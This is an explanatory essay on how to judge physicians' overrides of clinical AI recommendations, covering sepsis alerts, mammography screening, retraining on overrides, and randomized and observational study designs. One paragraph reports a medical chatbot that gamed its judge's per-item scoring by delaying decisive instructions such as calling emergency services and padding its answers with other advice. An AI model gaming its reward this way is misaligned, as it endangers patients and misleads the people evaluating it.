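Suppose that at each of two hospitals, an AI makes 1,000 yes/no recommendations, 800 of them right, and physicians override 20% of the recommendations. At the first hospital, they override the 200 wrong ones, so all 1,000 decisions are correct. At the second, they override at random, rejecting 40 wrong recommendations and 160 right ones, so only 680 decisions are correct.

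A physician may also dismiss an alert that is correct but too late to be useful. *Tempo* (2025) describes two warning systems for severe sepsis. Clinicians largely saw the first as redundant because it mostly identified patients they were already monitoring or treating. Its developers then built a second system to predict sepsis earlier, but it led to even fewer changes in care. Patients were often stable when the alert appeared, and clinicians had no agreed steps to take. A dismissed alert from either system does not establish that the AI was wrong about the patient or that the clinician made a mistake.

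An AI's warning may even come from the physician's own actions. If she suspects sepsis and orders a blood test, the AI can treat the order as a sign of risk and raise an alarm. She dismisses the alarm because she is already acting, and the log records an override of a correct warning. Yang and colleagues report that an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 62% of the time when researchers counted all its predictions before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they left out predictions made after clinicians had begun planning treatment, the figure fell to 47%, slightly worse than a coin toss. The restriction also changed which patients and predictions counted, so the loss of clinicians' clues may not explain the whole drop. An updated version lost only about two points in a similar test.

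Many hospitals let clinicians mute an alert for a while, so one dismissal can also keep later alerts out of the log. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found that when researchers modelled muting, the updated Epic system did barely better than chance, at 53%. Patients who eventually developed sepsis often had false alarms early on, and muting those also silenced the later alerts that mattered. The log would show one reasonable override but not the alerts that muting suppressed.

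Singh and colleagues divide overrides into five types, according to the clinician's reason:

- she knows something about the patient that the AI doesn't
- she has the same information and disagrees
- she agrees but lacks the time or staff to act
- a local protocol requires something else
- she lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the advice

Only the second type of override is straightforward evidence against the recommendation itself. The first may be a reason to give the AI more data. Clinicians rarely label their overrides this way, so software would have to guess the type from their past decisions and from what they did instead of following the recommendation.

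### Training an AI on overrides

Developers can also use overrides to retrain an AI, on the assumption that the physician's decision was better than the AI's advice. Singh and colleagues, who work for the healthcare company Altitude, argue that overrides are among the most valuable data a clinical AI produces, but they also explain how learning from overrides can go wrong.

Singh and colleagues give the example of a 67-year-old with heart failure. Guidelines recommend an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that lowers the risk of hospitalization for heart failure by about 26%, and the AI recommends starting one. But 35 of 50 primary care clinicians refer the patient to a cardiologist instead, because they aren't confident about starting the drug themselves. An AI that treats each override as evidence against the recommendation will learn to stop making it. Singh and colleagues call this suppression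 bias. It most affects advice that is correct but difficult to follow, and patients may wait longer for a drug that would help them.

The error can become permanent. Once the AI stops recommending the drug, clinicians can't accept or reject the advice, so they produce no new evidence that the advice was right. The override rate falls, which looks like progress. If patients later deteriorate, the log has no entry linking this to the missing recommendation.

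The proposed solution is to give more weight to clinicians who are skilled at the task. Suppose 70 inexperienced clinicians reject the drug and 30 experienced ones accept it. With equal weights, the vote is 70 to 30 against the drug, and the AI learns to avoid it. If each inexperienced clinician counts for 0.3 of an experienced one, the vote becomes 30 to 21 in favour. But if each counts for 0.5, the vote is 35 to 30 against, and the AI still wrongly learns to avoid the drug. So the method needs a good estimate of each clinician's skill.

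That estimate is the weak point, because the system rates clinicians partly by how well its current model of the best treatment predicts their decisions, then updates that model mainly from the clinicians it rates as skilled. A specialist who is right to reject a bad recommendation could therefore get a low rating and have less influence on the AI. Singh and colleagues recognise that this is circular and propose checking the retrained AI against patients' outcomes. But that check requires a fair comparison between patients whose clinicians accepted the advice and those whose clinicians overrode it, which the records can't easily provide. They have not yet published a test of the method, and their numbers are illustrations.

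Replacing physicians' overrides with an AI judge's scores doesn't remove the problem. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a medical chatbot that earned points for each item of good advice. It learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and make up the lost points by adding other advice. When assessed on physician-written criteria not used in training, its answers were less appropriate than before training. In another study, a new prompt reduced what a judge considered unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points, but it also cut the share of correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

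The London readers were right in 2,307 of their overrides and wrong in 93. If a developer labelled all 2,400 mammograms "no cancer" to train the AI, 96% of the labels would be correct. But in at least 48 of the 93 women with cancer, the AI had marked a tumour in the right place. Training on those labels would probably reduce its false alarms but also teach it to miss some of the cancers that radiologists find hardest to see.

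## Study designs that can show whether overrides help

Counts of past overrides are misleading because hospitals test only some patients, treat only some, and keep incomplete records. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by planning the comparison before the disagreements happen. For a diagnosis, they often need only find out who was right. For a treatment, they also need to know what would have happened to the patient under the other decision, which usually requires randomization.

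### Following up every disagreement

In the simplest design, the physician and the AI judge each case separately. Whenever they disagree, researchers find out the correct answer, regardless of what the physician decided to do. They then count how often only the AI was right and how often only the physician was right. The design assumes that neither judgment influenced the other, and that researchers check patients whose AI flags the physician dismissed as thoroughly as the rest.

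Lehnen and colleagues carried out the first half of this design at their German screening unit. Two radiologists read each mammogram without the AI's score, which they saw only if the case went to a consensus conference. All 15,356 women had all three readings, so the researchers could identify the cancers that only the AI had found. They point out that a trial can't show this if only some of the women get AI reading.

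The conference dismissed 712 of the 861 cases that only the AI had flagged, and the study ended before the next screening round could show whether any of those women had cancer. The paper counts a case as negative if further tests found no cancer, or if nobody recommended further tests. Under that definition, every dismissed flag counts as a false positive. The definition also gives the radiologists and the AI a combined sensitivity of 100% (115 of 115 cancers), because it counts only the cancers they found. If 1% of the 712 women had cancer, the true total would be at least 122 and the sensitivity at most 94%.

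The London arbitration study followed women up, but its readers' decisions affected no patients. To study real decisions with complete outcome data, a programme has to follow the women it dismissed through to their next screening round.

Physicians' readings can also become less independent of the AI over time. The radiologists in Lehnen's study learned the AI's result at each conference, and the paper warns that this may have affected how they read later scans. A radiologist who has seen the AI catch several faint distortions may start looking for them herself. That is good for patients, but her later readings no longer show what a physician would do without AI.

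### Randomizing whether the physician sees the advice

If the decision changes what happens to the patient, researchers can randomize whether the physician sees the AI's advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows what such a trial can establish. The researchers applied their method to a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether newly arrested people must pay cash bail or can leave on a signed promise to return. A scoring system recommends one or the other. The researchers had its recommendation for every case, but the judge saw it in only about half, chosen at random.

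When a judge demands bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved without it. The same gap in the evidence arises when a physician gives antibiotics, because nobody learns whether the patient would have stayed well without them.

Suppose an AI recommends antibiotics for 2,000 hospital patients who may be developing sepsis. A computer shows the advice for a random half of them and hides it for the rest.

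| | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Treated | 400 | 500 |
| Untreated and deteriorated | 60 | 40 |
| Untreated and stayed well | 540 | 460 |
| Deteriorated, treated or not | 70 | 55 |

Showing the advice reduced missed cases from 60 to 40. Needless treatments are harder to count, because a treated patient who stays well might have stayed well without antibiotics. But randomization makes the groups alike, so about the same number of patients in each would have stayed well without them. When physicians saw the advice, 80 fewer of these patients went untreated, so 80 more received antibiotics they didn't need. Researchers can learn this difference even though they can't learn the total number of needless treatments in either group. Showing the advice led to 20 fewer missed cases and 80 more needless treatments, which is worthwhile if a missed case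 is more than four times as bad as a needless treatment.

Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their method judges a decision only by what would have happened without treatment. A patient who would have died with or without antibiotics still counts as a missed case if the physician didn't treat him.

The method also assumes that the advice affects patients only through the physician's decision. This assumption would fail if a nurse noticed the AI's warning and watched the patient more closely. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same assumption in research that treats an algorithm's recommendation as an encouragement to act.

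Advice in one case also must not change decisions in another. A physician who learns something from the AI on Monday may use it on Tuesday for a patient whose advice is hidden, which makes the advice look less useful than it is. To reduce this problem, Ben-Michael and colleagues used only people's first arrests. The Kenyan trial reduced it by randomizing clinicians. The Nashville trial of blood-clot predictions randomized hospital stays, so a doctor could have patients in both groups.

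PRAIM, the German screening study, was not randomized because radiologists chose which scans to read with the AI. They seem to have used it more for easy scans, since the AI tagged 59.4% of scans as normal in the AI group and 53.3% in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this difference and for which radiologists read each scan. They then repeated the analysis, replacing the AI with a placebo that should have had no effect, and found a difference in cancer detection of only 0.8%.

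The paper concludes that no bias remained. But the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so bias could still explain a good part of the 17.6% rise in cancer detection. Having a computer randomly choose which scans displayed the AI's result would have removed most of that doubt. This would have needed little extra software, because the system was already analysing the scans whose results it hid.

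### Why such a trial measures the offer of advice

In the sepsis example, physicians who saw the advice overrode it for 500 patients. If seeing the advice never discouraged a physician from giving antibiotics, all 500 would also have gone untreated with the advice hidden. The two groups then differ only in the treatment of another 100 patients, whose physicians gave antibiotics because of the advice, and these patients account for the 15 fewer deteriorations.

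The trial therefore measures the benefit of advice that physicians accepted, but it provides little evidence about whether the 500 overrides were wise. Of the 500 patients whose physicians overrode the advice, 40 deteriorated, but some of them might have done so even with antibiotics. Some of the 460 who stayed well may have avoided a serious side effect of the drugs.

In the Wisconsin trial, the judge decided against the recommendation in 30.1% of cases without seeing it and in 24.5% after seeing it. Showing the recommendation therefore removed fewer than one in five of the disagreements, and it made no significant difference to how often the judge was wrong. The experiment has no comparison group for the remaining disagreements, so a trial of this kind can leave most of them unexplained.

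The same data can give a range for how well the AI would do alone. They can't give an exact figure because, when the AI advises against treatment and the physician treats anyway, nobody sees what would have happened without treatment. If there are 30 such patients, the AI alone might have missed anywhere from none to all 30. In Wisconsin, the range was narrow enough to show that the scoring system alone would have been wrong more often than the judge about who would miss a court date and who would commit a violent crime. It tended to recommend bail for more people who would have behaved well without it.

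Researchers can also run a newer system on the old cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this with an LLM, which also performed worse than the judge. A hospital could use one trial this way to assess several generations of AI, although the limits will be wide for any system that often advises against treatments the physicians gave.

### Randomizing whose answer prevails

To test overrides themselves, researchers have to intervene when a physician and the AI disagree. The physician records her own answer, sees the AI's and then makes her decision. If she decides to override, a computer chooses at random whether her decision or the AI's recommendation stands. The difference in outcomes between the two groups of patients is the effect of letting physicians override the AI in cases like these. If the computer chose before she had seen the AI's answer, the trial would instead compare her first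 opinion with the AI's.

The design assumes that staff carry out whichever decision the computer picks, and that physicians don't decide differently because it may reverse them. A physician who knows that only half of her overrides will stand might override only when she feels strongly, or override more often because she feels less responsible.

Such a trial is ethical only if well-informed physicians could reasonably choose either option and the patients agree to take part. That rules out randomizing whether patients with suspected meningitis get antibiotics. A trial might be ethical for the choice between two insulin doses within safe limits, or between recalling a woman with a faint mark now and taking another image in six months.

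Physicians must also be able to withdraw a patient when they know a decisive fact that the AI lacks, as in Meehl's broken-leg example. Those overrides are probably among the best, so excluding them will make the AI look better than it would in a trial of all disagreements. The trial should report how many patients physicians withdrew and why.

The 2023 insulin trial partly resembled this design, but the AI and the physicians did not give competing answers about the same patient. The trial tested which of them should do the whole job, rather than whose answer should be followed when they disagree.

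A hospital could also randomize only one kind of override, such as dismissals of the AI's flags. In the earlier example of breast screening, a panel dismissed 900 of the AI's flags, and nine of those women had cancer. If the hospital had recalled a random 300 of the 900 anyway, it would have expected to find about three cancers, without waiting years for follow-up. The estimate would be rough, since three in 300 is compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 2.9%. About 297 of the recalls would have been needless.

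### How many disagreements a trial needs

Suppose a physician and an AI judge 10,000 cases and disagree on 500 (5%). The AI is right in 300 of the disagreements (60%) and the physician in the other 200. Always following the AI then produces 100 more correct decisions than always following the physician. That is a difference in accuracy of 20 percentage points among the disagreements, but only one percentage point across all 10,000 cases.

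Suppose also that the AI and the physician are right in 90% of the cases where they agree. Following the AI in every disagreement then gives an overall accuracy of 88.5%, and following the physician gives 87.5%. The table shows roughly how many cases a trial would need for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The second row assumes that one in ten wrong decisions harms the patient and that right decisions cause no harm.

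| What the trial measures | Randomizing every case | Randomizing only disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the decision was correct | 33,000 cases | 190 disagreements, from 3,800 cases |
| Whether the patient came to harm | 370,000 cases | 3,700 disagreements, from 74,000 cases |

Randomizing every case is inefficient because 95% of the patients get the same decision under either rule, so they add chance variation without adding to the difference between the rules. To randomize only disagreements, the hospital has to record the physician's answer before anyone acts on it, so that it can identify them in time.

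Even the smaller trials may be too large for one hospital if patients' health is the outcome. A hospital with 10,000 such cases a year would need more than seven years to collect 3,700 disagreements, and by then it would probably have replaced the AI. Several hospitals could pool their disagreements if they used the same system and asked the same question.

Good judgement could also add more than the one-point difference. A physician who overrode the AI in exactly the 200 cases where it was wrong would get 90.5% of all cases right, two points more than if she always followed it. A trial that compares only the two fixed rules can't detect this skill. To measure it, researchers would have to let some physicians see the AI's answer and make the final decision themselves.

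### Patients who see whichever physician is on duty

Hospitals sometimes assign patients to radiologists almost at random without intending to. If scans go to whichever radiologist is working that day, the radiologists in a department see similar patients over thousands of cases. Differences in their decisions and their patients' outcomes then probably come from the radiologists.

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, used this kind of assignment to study how radiologists diagnose pneumonia. The study did not test AI advice, but it is a warning to anyone who plans to study overrides this way. In *Selection with Skills*, a summary of an earlier version, Chan reports that radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also had a higher rate of it among the patients they had cleared. If radiologists differed only in how readily they diagnosed pneumonia,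 those who diagnosed it more often would have missed fewer cases. According to SIEPR, the Stanford institute where two of the three economists work, the study covered more than 4 million possible cases, and differences in skill explained nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases.

Suppose two physicians each receive 1,000 AI warnings about comparable patients. One overrides 200 and the other 300, and the second physician's patients have five more bad outcomes. If she overrode the same 200 warnings as her colleague and 100 more, the extra overrides caused the five bad outcomes. But she may be worse at recognising false warnings, and her 300 could be a largely different set. In that case, telling her to override less often would not solve the problem, because she would still override the wrong warnings.

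A simple comparison of physicians who override often with those who seldom do assumes that both groups are equally skilled and treat patients equally well in other respects. Chan and colleagues' method allows skill and readiness to act to vary separately, but it can only partly tell them apart.

### Limits on what nobody saw

Comparing physicians can also narrow down how many cancers are among the flags they dismiss. Suppose two radiologists each review AI flags for 1,000 comparable women. The first recalls 800 women and finds 40 cancers, while the second recalls 500 and finds 30. Leaving chance aside, the second group must also contain at least 40 cancers, so the second radiologist missed at least ten among the 500 women she didn't recall, or at least 2%.

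The upper limit is of little use without a further assumption. If all 200 women whom the first radiologist dismissed had cancer, the second radiologist would have missed 210 cancers. But the women the first radiologist dismissed were probably no more likely to have cancer than those she recalled, of whom 5% did. If so, at most ten of the 200 had cancer, and the second radiologist missed cancer in between ten and 20 women, or 2% to 4% of those she dismissed.

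Whether those dismissals were a mistake depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless recall. If it is 60 times as bad, recalling a woman is better whenever her chance of cancer is above 1.6%. Even the lower limit is higher than that, so the second radiologist should have recalled all 500 women rather than dismissing them all. If a missed cancer is 30 times as bad, the threshold is about 3.2%, and we can't tell from the data whether the dismissals were a mistake. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives a general method for calculating such limits. The method can also use other evidence, such as patients' later health.

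Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, turned limits of this kind into a test for mistakes and applied it to New York City judges' decisions about whom to detain before trial. A judge who seems to have made a mistake may have learned something in the courtroom that isn't in the data, or may weigh the consequences differently. The same explanations could apply to a physician who overrides an AI. Rambachan proves that no pattern of decisions can rule them out without further assumptions.

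The test makes two assumptions. One is that judges see comparable defendants, which puts an upper limit on how many of the detained would have missed a court date. The other is that some facts, such as a defendant's record of missing court, matter to the judge only as evidence of risk. Under these assumptions, a judge is making systematic mistakes if some of the people she releases miss court more often than the people she detains possibly could have. At least 20% of the judges failed the test.

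When an algorithm replaced those judges only where they made such mistakes, among defendants at the extremes of predicted risk, the results were at least as good as the judges' own. Replacing them for every decision was riskier. In a 2022 version of the paper, Rambachan estimated that full replacement could make the worst-case result up to 25% worse, depending on how much harm one attributes to detention.

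A hospital could use the same method to check whether the patients a physician sends home are at higher risk than the highest possible risk for those she admits. But the second assumption is harder to defend in medicine. Severe heart failure, for example, makes an 84-year-old patient more likely to deteriorate, and it may also change which treatments the patient would want.

### Physicians' tests compared with predicted risk

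In a study published in 2022, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer compared emergency physicians' decisions about whom to test for a heart attack with an algorithm's estimates of each patient's risk. The physicians tested many patients whom the algorithm had rated as low risk, and the test results confirmed those ratings. The physicians also left some high-risk patients untested. These patients had no test results, so the researchers looked at their later health and found that many went on to have serious heart problems or die.

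An untested patient's later heart attack doesn't prove that a test would have helped him, because he may have been too frail for the treatment that would have followed. The researchers therefore also compared emergency shifts with higher and lower testing rates. The differences in these rates had little to do with which patients arrived. This comparison supported their conclusion that physicians were testing too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones.

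The physicians had not seen the algorithm's predictions, so none of their decisions was an override. The method can show which kinds of patients a physician and an AI would disagree about, and which of the two would be right more often. It can't predict what the physician would do after seeing the AI's prediction.

### Drug alerts in intensive care

More direct evidence comes from a 2018 study by Adrian Wong and colleagues, who followed 2,448 overridden drug alerts in the intensive-care units of one American hospital. The alerts warned of problems such as allergies, excessive doses and dangerous combinations. Reviewers judged about 82% of the overrides appropriate. Actual or potential harm from the drug followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones.

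This is good evidence that reviewers can pick out the more dangerous overrides. It is weaker evidence about how much harm the overrides caused, because the study did not compare them with similar cases in which clinicians accepted the alert. Accepting an alert can also hurt a patient, for example by withholding a painkiller or an antibiotic. Judging from the figures, about 55 of the roughly 130 harmful or potentially harmful events followed overrides that the reviewers had approved, because there were so many approved overrides.

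The alerts came from conventional decision-support software, and such alerts are easier to review than an AI's predictions. A pharmacist can check whether a patient is allergic to penicillin, but can't check in the same way whether an AI was right to put a patient's risk of sepsis at 12%. To learn how overriding such a prediction affects patients, a hospital would still need a comparison group.

### What to record for each disagreement

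If nobody records a physician's first opinion or the software version she used, the hospital can't recover either one months later. The table lists the minimum a hospital should record for each disagreement, with an invented entry for the woman with the marked mammogram.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The AI's answer, score and software version | Suspicious patch in the left breast, 64 out of 100, version 3.2 |
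| The physician's first answer and probability | No recall, 1% chance of cancer |
| Whether and when the physician saw the AI's answer, and whether chance decided this | Yes, one minute after her first answer; not randomized |
| The information each of them had | Radiologist: this mammogram and the last one. AI: this mammogram only |
| The final decision, who made it and why | No recall; the radiologist found the patch unchanged in three years |
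| The tests and treatment that followed | None |
| The outcome, the method of checking it and the date | Next mammogram and cancer registry, due in two years; location of any tumour |

The software can fill in most of these entries, but the physician has to supply her first answer, her probability estimate and her reason. The form should let her write the reason in her own words as well as choose it from a menu. If the hospital mutes or hides some of the AI's advice, it should record that advice too.

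A study of overrides should also keep the same record for a random sample of cases in which the physician and the AI agreed. Without those cases, researchers can't find the errors they share, or notice if the AI is getting worse and physicians are repeating its mistakes.

The outcome is the entry most likely to stay blank, because nobody at the hospital has a reason to look up a woman two years after she gets the all-clear. On the day of the disagreement, the hospital should therefore set a date for checking her outcome and name the person who will do it.
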